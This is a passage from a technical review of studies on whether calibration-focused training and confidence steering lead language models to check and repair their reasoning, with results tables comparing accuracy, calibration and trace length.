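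When he put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77, compared with 0.50 for shuffled labels. The model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, about as much as in the first version, so training on wrong answers was probably not the main cause. This supports the finding that true labels can teach a model to recognize its likely errors, but not the finding that its answers improve. The model had no reasoning trace for training to change, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such training makes models check their work.

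In a closer follow-up, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) also trained only the confidence number, but on larger models that already reason at length. They used four models with up to 20 billion parameters. They stopped each reasoning trace at several points, usually just before the word "Wait", and had the model give its current answer. The label was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to that answer's tokens, and took no account of whether the answer was right.

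This training shortened the average trace by 10% to 19% in tokens, depending on the model, across five tests of mathematics, science and coding, with no significant change in average accuracy. As in the CSFT experiment, the effect depended on the labels being correct. In a test on two of the models, true labels shortened traces by about 12% and 10%, while shuffled labels left one model's traces the same length and made the other's 4% longer.

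Hosseini and colleagues used a classifier to sort the sentences of each trace into eight kinds of activity, including verification. The share of each kind changed only slightly, so the models did not shorten their traces by cutting verification in particular. The total amount of verification must still have fallen roughly in proportion to the length of the traces.

The models' different starting points may explain why CSFT lengthened responses while this training shortened them. Jang and colleagues began with models that almost never checked their work. The reasoning models often continued long after they had settled on an answer. Nemotron-Nano-8B, for example, wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after the probability of its current answer first reached 95%. Both kinds of training might strengthen the link between uncertainty and further work, adding checks where a model does too few and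 removing them where it does too many. Hosseini and colleagues found that further reasoning helped most when confidence was low, but they did not show that their training shortened traces mainly where confidence was high.

Their labels also differ from a calibration incentive, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. They also tested labels closer to a calibration incentive, set to 100% if the current answer was right and 2% if it was wrong. Traces became 6% longer in one model and 3% shorter in the other, and accuracy did not improve in either.

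## Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

CSFT trains only the confidence number, so any change in the reasoning is a side effect. RLCR rewards the whole response, so it could directly make checking more common. Damani and colleagues released the method in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They found much better calibration but little change in the reasoning before the answer.

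One experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, and another trained it on Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems. The HotpotQA prompt told the model to list specific ways its solution could be wrong, but only in the analysis after the answer. The model could correct mistakes only in the reasoning before the answer, where the prompt did not ask it to check its work.

### Noticing missing evidence

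Each of the 20,000 HotpotQA training questions came with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, these included both paragraphs needed for the answer, for another third only one, and for the rest neither. A model can therefore learn a lot about its chance of being right from whether the needed paragraphs are present, without checking its answer.

The RLCR model's confidence was most informative when evidence was sometimes missing. On held-out questions with the same mix, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 on questions that had both paragraphs. Its accuracy on the mixed questions was 44.4%, slightly below the correctness-only model's 46.0%.

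One of the mixed questions asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor. None of the eight paragraphs states it. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. In its reasoning before the answer, it wrote that the paragraphs did not give his nationality and that he had appeared in French and Italian films. It repeated both points in its analysis after the answer. The correctness-only model wrote that Sernas was American and did not mention the missing evidence.

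In this example, the two rewards led to different reasoning as well as different confidence. But the untrained base model also flagged the missing nationality, and answered "Italian" with 80% confidence. The calibration reward may therefore have preserved a behavior that correctness-only training removed. Flagging the gap is also not self-verification, because the model did it before it had an answer to test.

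### Where the extra tokens come from

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's responses were better calibrated and much longer than the correctness-only model's. Damani and colleagues tested both models with and without the written analysis to see how much of the calibration improvement came from the analysis and how much from the reward.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
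| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness-only, told to write an analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RLCR, told to skip the analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Most of the extra length comes from the prompt. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis added 132 tokens. RLCR responses were 25 tokens longer than that model's when both wrote an analysis and 21 tokens longer when neither did, and some of those 21 tokens were the confidence number and its tags. So the reasoning before the answer grew by about a sentence at most, on average.

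The calibration gain, by contrast, comes mostly from the reward, since the analysis prompt reduced the correctness-only model's ECE by only 0.03.

The comparison changes the prompt only at test time. A model trained without writing analyses might have learned to reason differently, for example by expressing uncertainty before giving its answer.

### Do the analyses find errors?

For maths, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, leaving out those that another model, LLaMA-8B, solved more than 70% of the time. They used a simpler prompt because detailed instructions for the analysis brought no further benefit. Averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and held-out Big-Math problems, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR versus 72.9% with correctness-only training, ECE was 0.10 versus 0.26, and AUROC was 0.67 versus 0.47.

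The researchers describe the maths analyses as generic, often with no reasoning about particular steps, and give the analysis of the answer 71 in the film problem as an example. The confidence numbers were not very informative either. On MATH-500, the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.23, and it would have scored 0.24 by stating its average accuracy on every question. On GSM8K it scored 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.09 for this baseline. Its advantage over the baseline was larger on the Big-Math problems, where it scored 0.18 against 0.22.

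To get more specific analyses, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1 verify the base model's solutions to 500 problems step by step, then trained the model to imitate these examples, which contained no confidence numbers. After RLCR training, its AUROC on maths rose to 0.78, and its Brier score on MATH-500 fell to 0.19.

This is the model that correctly identified its mistake in the film problem but kept the answer of 76. Its average accuracy, 72.2%, was no better than without the fine-tuning, so the warm-up improved assessment without producing more right answers. Because the model learned to check from another model's examples during the warm-up, the calibration reward can't be solely responsible for the checking. The reward may have made those checks more accurate, or it may only have taught the model to turn their results into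 a number.

The warm-up also lowered accuracy on tests outside maths from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer tags. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Do the analyses carry information?

Written reasoning doesn't always affect what a model does next, so the analysis might not affect the confidence number. Damani and colleagues tested this by training separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. One kind received the correctness-only model's HotpotQA responses, which had no analysis, and the other received RLCR responses with the confidence number removed.

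Classifiers with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters made better predictions from the RLCR responses, but those with 7 billion did about equally well with either kind of response. The researchers conclude that a small classifier needs the analysis to work out what a large one can infer from the solution alone. The RLCR models also have 7 billion parameters, so if the researchers are right, the analysis may add little that the models could not infer without it.

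However, the two sets of responses differ in more than the analysis. As the Sernas example shows, the reasoning before an RLCR model's answer may contain doubts, which a small classifier could use instead of the analysis. Comparing RLCR responses with and without their analyses would isolate the analysis's effect.

Another experiment suggests that the confidence number depends more on the solution than on the exact wording of the analysis. When the researchers sampled several analyses of the same solution, their confidence numbers usually differed little. The numbers varied noticeably more when the model solved the question again from the beginning. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of one solution improved the Brier score only modestly.

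On maths, a separate classifier that read the correctness-only model's solutions reached an AUROC of 0.78, the same as RLCR with the warm-up. So step-by-step analysis was no better at identifying wrong answers than a trained classifier that wrote no analysis.

### Better answers outside the training domain

The main sign that RLCR might improve answers comes from tests unlike its training data. After both models were trained on HotpotQA, the RLCR model averaged 56.2% accuracy on six other datasets, and the correctness-only model averaged 53.9%. Two maths tests account for nearly all of the difference. The RLCR model scored 86.3% on GSM8K and 45.4% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% and 38.6% for the correctness-only model.

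The advantage does not depend on the uncertainty analysis, since accuracy was 56.5% without it. Even without the analysis, the RLCR model wrote 179 tokens per response on these datasets, compared with 142 for the correctness-only model, so it may have reasoned slightly more before answering.

But the base model had scored 46.8% on MATH-500 before any training, so on that test RLCR mostly preserved an ability that correctness-only training on HotpotQA weakened. When the researchers trained on maths, the advantage disappeared. RLCR scored 59.8% on MATH-500 and 89.6% on GSM8K, compared with 59.2% and 90.6% for correctness-only training.

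*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the HotpotQA training with the same base model. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 73% to 49% with correctness-only training and to 66% with RLCR. On MATH-500, it fell from 45% to 30% with correctness-only training and to 33% with RLCR. This again suggests that a calibration reward limits the damage from training on a narrow task. These scores show no sign of a new ability to find and fix mistakes.

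### How much accuracy does RLCR cost?

Lee and Lee also trained three models on Big-Math to compare RLCR with their own method. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained two more models on a mixture of maths and HotpotQA. The studies used different tests, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Starting model | Correctness-only | RLCR |
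|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 64.0% | 64.2% |

The Llama model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, lost far more accuracy than the others. But its loss of 7.4 percentage points is an average of five equally weighted tests, and one of them, AMC 2023, has only 40 problems. The model solved 18 of these after RLCR and 28 after correctness-only training, which accounts for about 5 of the 7.4 points. On the larger tests, RLCR lowered its accuracy by 1 point on GSM8K, 3 on Big-Math and 5 on MATH-500.

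The reward gives a model less incentive to improve answers that are probably wrong, so a modest loss on hard problems would be consistent with it. With RLCR, the 4-billion-parameter model of He and colleagues gained 4 points on MATH-500 and lost about 5 on the much harder AIME 2024, which also fits. Their 30-billion-parameter model showed almost no difference on either test. None of these results suggests that RLCR makes a model noticeably better at correcting itself on the kind of problem it trains on.

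Some attempts to use the reward have not even produced hedging. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions, using a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs had little tuning, so they show only that calibration is not always easy to achieve. One possible reason is the problem Wang and colleagues identified, that training can't reinforce low confidence if the model almost never states it.

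### A second confidence number for the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in that answer all the same. Lee and Lee try to prevent this by having the model state two numbers: its confidence that the reasoning is correct, r, and its confidence that the answer is correct, a. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

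- for a right answer, 0.4 × (a − r)²
- for a wrong answer, 0.15 × r²

Suppose the answer is right and the model is 90% confident in it but only 50% confident in the reasoning. RLCR alone would give a reward of 0.99, and the extra penalty of 0.064 lowers this to about 0.93. If the answer is wrong and the model is 80% confident in the reasoning, the extra penalty is 0.096.

Neither penalty depends on whether the reasoning was sound. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a short calculation shows that the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. Those values are the same for flawless reasoning and for a lucky guess, as long as the chance of a right answer is 60%. Because the answer confidence that maximizes reward is slightly below the true chance, the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. Rewarding slightly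 lower confidence might help on unfamiliar tasks, where trained models tend to be overconfident.

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in all three Big-Math comparisons and lost less accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC had a maths accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.18, compared with 54.8% and 0.22 for RLCR. About three quarters of the difference in accuracy comes from AIME 2024, where RL-ARC solved four problems and RLCR solved two.

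Lee and Lee also tested whether the reasoning improved. They measured how many of all responses showed "shallow reasoning", meaning a right answer with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning. Another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. Compared with the base model, RL-ARC reduced shallow reasoning more than RLCR or correctness-only training did.

That finding is relevant to the quality of reasoning but is little evidence about whether models check their work. The rate can fall because a model reasons better, or because some of its lucky guesses become wrong answers. Several of the tests also contain questions about isolated facts, for which sound reasoning is hard to define. Lee and Lee acknowledge that the judge made errors.

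A control experiment in the same paper clarifies what the training taught. The researchers randomly reassigned RL-ARC's confidence numbers among its answers. This keeps the mix of high and low confidence but removes the information about which answers are right.

| Brier score, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| RL-ARC, confidence shuffled | 0.25 | 0.27 |
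| RL-ARC | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Lee and Lee point out that the real confidence numbers scored better than the shuffled ones, so the gain did not come only from a change in the spread of confidence. But the shuffled numbers still gave about nine tenths of the improvement on maths and almost all of it on the other tests. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore required only hedging, meaning lower confidence overall.

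### Rewards for making the correct answer likely

RLCR's format requires some text about uncertainty. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) studied a related reward without this requirement in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, and in some settings the reasoning almost disappeared.

The model writes a reasoning trace, and the training program then calculates how probable the model considers the reference answer, which is the answer given in the training data. The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

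R = log P(reference answer | question, trace)

This reward is the logarithmic scoring rule. After each trace, the model's probabilities for every possible answer amount to a forecast, and the reference answer is the outcome. Like the Brier score, the rule is proper and penalizes confident errors. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds only 0.7. If the reward were the probability itself, both changes would add 0.49.

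RLCR scores the confidence that the model states in its own answer, and adds a separate reward if that answer is right. The log-probability reward scores how probable the model makes the reference answer, so it needs neither a stated confidence nor a sampled answer. The model can't increase this reward by stating lower confidence, only by making the reference answer more probable. A useful check in the trace would do that, but so would adding other helpful text or leaving out text that makes the reference answer less probable.

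Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models. Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain maths problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (replies to general instructions), have long answers that a program can't check. The table shows the average trace length in tokens before and after training with the log-probability reward.

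| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 327 → 299 | 222 → 381 |
| DeepScaleR | 355 → 437 | 218 → 533 |
| NuminaProof | 474 → 9 | 226 → 5 |
| Alpaca | 134 → 14 | 84 → 17 |

About five of those tokens are formatting, so the models had almost stopped reasoning before writing a proof. They predicted the reference proofs about as well as models fine-tuned to write them without a reasoning trace.

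On the maths problems, traces became shorter at first and then recovered. When the model always chose its most probable next token, final accuracy was similar to that of correctness-only training (43.3% against 42.7% for Llama on MATH). When the model sampled its answers according to their probabilities, accuracy was lower (34.7% against 41.4%). Training with the log-probability reward had taught it to hedge by spreading its probability over more of the plausible answers, which only shows when the model samples.

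The researchers found a likely cause for the initial shortening. Before training, longer traces for the same question tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the reward favoured shorter traces from the start. They don't fully understand why trace length recovered only for checkable answers. One suggestion is that useful long traces take more training to learn. Another is that a model can do the necessary work inside the network while it writes a long proof, but not while it writes a short answer.

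A penalty for short traces and a stronger penalty for departing from the original model both prevented the collapse in trace length, but performance got worse. In earlier work that Kwiatkowski and colleagues discuss, a related reward beat fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training, so the loss of reasoning may not be permanent.

The logarithm alone doesn't explain the collapse. A reward based on the average probability of each token in the reference answer also cut proof traces to about ten tokens. When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier score in RLCR with the logarithmic score, HotpotQA accuracy was 59.5% and ECE 0.07, only slightly worse than with the Brier score. Neither kind of reward gives credit for reasoning itself, so a model keeps the reasoning that raises its score and whatever text the format requires.

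### Repairs and answers that get worse

The RLCR and RL-ARC papers report accuracy, calibration and length, but they don't count how often a check changes an answer. Nyandwi and colleagues counted self-corrections in thousands of traces, though not to test a calibration reward. The necessary accounting is simple. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which is about questions on videos, compares a model's first answer with its answer after reflection. If a is the accuracy of first answers, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection repairs and δ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

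final accuracy = a + ρ(1 − a) − δa

Reflection helps a model that is right 80% of the time at first only if the repair rate is more than four times the spoiling rate. In the video experiments, reflection lowered accuracy before training. After reinforcement learning on correct outcomes, reflection raised accuracy. The first answers were no more accurate than before, so the improvement came from reflection.

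*SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing repair under a calibration reward. Its model, based on Qwen3.5-2B, solves a problem, judges its solution correct or incorrect and states a confidence. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 85%. Otherwise it gets its solution and verdict back in a new prompt, without being told whether the answer was right, and tries again, up to ten times.

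The training reward combines a Brier term for the model's confidence with direct rewards for correcting wrong answers and leaving right ones unchanged. Other terms reward correct verdicts and penalize confident approval of wrong answers. The whole system averaged 56.3% on seven maths tests, compared with 42.7% for correctness-only training with a single attempt, but most of the system's components are unrelated to calibration.

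Removing only the Brier term lowered accuracy to 53.6%. That drop is larger than the variation across three training runs of the full method, which was about 0.7 percentage points either way. This is some of the best available evidence that a calibration reward can improve accuracy.

However, the benefit may come from better decisions about when to stop rather than from better repairs. Without the Brier term, the share of problems on which the model stopped early with a wrong answer rose from 29.9% to 33.8%, an increase large enough to account for the whole loss of accuracy.

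Stopping matters because further attempts often turn right answers into wrong ones. When Chen, Lin and Wang made the model use all ten attempts on GSM8K, it reached the right answer at some point on 92.5% of problems, but its last answer was right on only 73.6%. Across all seven tests, accuracy was 56.3% when the model chose when to stop, compared with at most 45.0% when every problem got the same number of attempts.

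Even with the full reward, the model was still confident in many of its mistakes. On 29.9% of problems, it stopped early with a wrong answer that it had judged correct with at least 85% confidence. These cases make up about two thirds of its final errors.

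## Whether low confidence causes checking and whether checking changes answers

Calibration training can improve answers through checking only if lower confidence leads a model to check more and those checks correct more answers than they make wrong. Experiments such as CSFT and RLCR test both steps together. Other researchers have studied the steps separately, in reasoning models without added calibration training.

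### Turning confidence up and down

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) changed a model's confidence in the middle of its reasoning to test whether low confidence causes checking. They used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and five benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge.

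In each trace, a language model marked the answer proposals, which are sentences where the reasoning arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the network, over 100 high-confidence proposals and separately over 100 low-confidence ones. Subtracting the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average gave them a confidence direction. Adding this direction to the activations as the model runs should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. Researchers call this steering.

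Subtracting the direction lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the 0–9 scale, depending on the model. Adding it raised confidence by only about 1 point, largely because stated confidence was already near the top of the scale for many proposals.

Steering also changed what the models did next. Without steering, a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" followed under 2% of the last proposals in traces and 52–62% of earlier proposals. Cheng and colleagues first steered only the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. They then steered every token from a proposal onwards and let the model finish. In the table, the changes in tokens and further proposals are for earlier proposals only.

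| Change from unsteered model | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking probability, confidence lowered | +36 points | +42 points | +40 points |
| Backtracking probability, confidence raised | −22 points | −22 points | −34 points |
| Tokens, confidence lowered | +3,472 | +2,183 | +1,877 |
| Tokens, confidence raised | −1,906 | −618 | −1,446 |
| Further proposals, confidence lowered | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.3 |
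| Further proposals, confidence raised | −6.2 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

On average, lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens and 4.8 proposals, and raising it removed about 1,300 tokens and 4.2 proposals. This is good evidence that low confidence can cause a model to go back over its work.

The researchers tested whether the direction might represent the decision to stop, with confidence only a by-product. They built a second direction from the difference between last proposals and earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it raised or lowered stated confidence by at most 0.6 points. So pushing a model to stop didn't make it much more confident, even though making it more confident pushed it to stop.

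The direction might also represent how far along the trace is, since confidence tends to rise towards the end. When Cheng and colleagues matched high- and low-confidence proposals for position in the trace, the resulting direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

Replacing the last proposal with a hedged sentence such as "Perhaps the answer is X" also raised the probability of backtracking, by 30 to 33 percentage points. In Qwen3, a neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points, so part of the effect may come from the editing itself. The hedges in RLCR's analyses come after the answer. If calibration training also makes a model hedge more before its answer, those hedges could lead to checks.

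### Confidence in ordinary traces

Steering is not training, and it applies a push that the model might never produce by itself. Without steering, a proposal's stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the model stopped there. The highest possible correlation was 0.59, because most proposals are not the last. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, where further checking could have helped most, the correlation was 0.01.

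The activations were more informative. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activations lay along the confidence direction. This measure correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3, and still at 0.36 and 0.58 in traces with wrong answers. The correlation was zero in the distilled model. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the distilled model had not, so this training may strengthen the link, but three models are too few to tell.

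A model's stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to the internal signal that affects whether it stops. Calibration incentives train the stated confidence, and if they don't change the internal signal, better calibration need not change how much the model checks. Models also sometimes stop for other reasons. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had already spent a long time on the problem and would go with its current answer.

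In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, without steering them. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict its final answer from part of a reasoning trace. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifted a lot.

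This fits the idea that models backtrack when they are unsure. However, the results were inconsistent on whether backtracking happened at the same points as the shifts. Difficulty could again cause both.

### The same answer, proposed again

The second step, from checking to better answers, looks much weaker. Depending on the model, 84–89% of the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed 5 to 9 times on average. Difficulty made little difference for Olmo 3, which repeated its only answer 8.6 times on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 9.7 times on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

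*First Try Matters* gives similar figures for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Across five maths benchmarks, more than 90% of reflections (the text between one candidate answer and the next) left the answer unchanged. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

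The 2% figure understates how well checking works, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is how often a model follows a wrong candidate answer with a right one. In two smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating Qwen3-8B, this happened only 4–6% of the time.

In the same experiment, training on examples of successful correction did not make the models noticeably better at correcting themselves. The training sets covered the same problems but differed in how many of the example traces corrected a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when none of the traces did so, and 5.3% when all of them did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%.

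The improvement from reinforcement learning on correct answers was also mostly in first answers. In two models compared before and after this training, the accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

Reflection still has some value. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first answer, the model used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The counts also leave out mistakes that a model catches before it proposes any answer. The self-corrections that Nyandwi and colleagues found in 15,282 responses could come at any point, which may be one reason they were more strongly associated with success.

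### Repairs when confidence is lower

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether lowering confidence leads to repair. They selected wrong proposals on questions that the model had answered correctly at some point, in the same trace or another, so that it was capable of a repair. They also selected right proposals on questions where the model had ended at least one trace with a wrong answer. Then they let the model continue from each proposal, with and without steering. The rates below combine all three models.

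| Outcome | Confidence lowered | Unsteered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, right final answer | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Lowering confidence led the model to correct 15 more wrong answers in 744 attempts, but also to change 15 more right answers to wrong ones in 652 attempts. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, lower confidence makes the model more likely to change its answer but hardly better at telling when it should. At these rates, lowering confidence would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 47% of the proposals were initially right.

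Overall accuracy also changed little. On the full set of test proposals, lowering confidence changed accuracy by +0.2 percentage points for Olmo 3, −0.7 for Qwen3 and −1.2 for the distilled model. Cheng and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept accuracy close to its original level, which partly explains the absence of a large loss. It doesn't explain the absence of a gain, because lowering confidence never raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points at any strength they tried. Doubling the strength made Olmo 3's continuations about 8,200 tokens longer than without steering, and its accuracy fell by 5.2 points.

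### Checks that the model ignores

A check can fail to improve an answer because it misses the error, but a model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, developed a way to measure how much each step of a trace affects the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for the step is

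½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% were in the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

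Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier reasoning and left a correct check in place. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer.

A low score doesn't always mean a step was useless. If a trace contains the same result twice, altering one copy may have little effect because the model can still use the other. But steering suggests models do sometimes disregard checks they could use. The researchers built a direction from the difference between high- and low-scoring steps, and adding it to the activations of a decorative check could make the model use the check and correct its earlier errors.

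Boppana and colleagues found that reasoning matters more for some questions than others. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could identify the final answer almost from the start, well before a reader of the trace could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader became more accurate together as the trace went on, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. Checks on easy questions are therefore more likely to come after the model has effectively settled on its answer.

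### Reasoning that affects the answer

Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make a model depend on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models with correctness-only rewards and tracked two measures:

- Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares the probability of the model's final answer after the full trace with its probability after each shorter part of the trace. It is the average difference between the two, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, CIR is close to zero.
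- Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether the trace contains enough information to reach an answer. Another model reads the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which it gives the same answer both times.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 types of puzzle and problem. Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the types and SR fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without reasoning scored about 5 percentage points higher than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

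Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini that explained each step as if to a student. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and SR at about 0.65, up from less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The second remedy is to add CIR or SR to the correctness reward, which raised both measures without any example traces but left accuracy about the same.

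That second result shows that a model can come to depend more on its reasoning without giving better answers, which could also happen in calibration training. CIR also doesn't measure checking well. A sound check that confirms an answer barely changes the answer's probability, so adding one to the end of a trace tends to lower CIR. Rewarding CIR could therefore discourage such checks. A better test would be to compare the effect of individual checks before and after calibration training, as Zhao and colleagues do for steps in general.

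### Does checking improve calibration?

Checking may also affect confidence, since a model that looks for problems with its answer should have a better idea of whether it is right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The paper's tables give identical scores for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, presumably by mistake, but the results for the other four also show better calibration in the reasoning models.

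Higher accuracy does not fully explain the advantage. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues removed different kinds of text from one model's reasoning traces and asked again for its answer and confidence, to find out which parts mattered. These are the results on TriviaQA.

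| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| No explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| No words of doubt, such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| No backtracking or alternatives | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing backtracking and alternatives from the reasoning trace hurt calibration most. ECE rose to about the level seen without any reasoning, and AUROC lost about half of its gain from the trace. Explicit reasoning about confidence mattered much less, which is consistent with the small benefit of RLCR's written analyses.

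The edited traces kept only the text that supported the final answer, so the model's overconfidence is not surprising. The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends partly on the alternatives in its trace. Accuracy was no lower with the edited traces, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needed to backtrack to answer correctly.

Another experiment separates assessment from repair more clearly. The researchers gave three ordinary models a few examples of a reasoning model's traces to imitate and tested them on two sets of factual questions. AUROC rose in all six comparisons, by 0.10 on average. Accuracy rose in two, fell in three and stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.4 percentage points on average. Slower reasoning helped these models recognize their errors but didn't make their answers more accurate. Repair may be especially hard on factual questions, though,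 because a model can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning can improve calibration or make it worse. The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning hardly improved accuracy, ECE rose.

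The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, which means the models became more confident in wrong answers. An informative check should on average lower confidence in them. However, looking only at these questions exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out every question where the extra reasoning led to a right answer.

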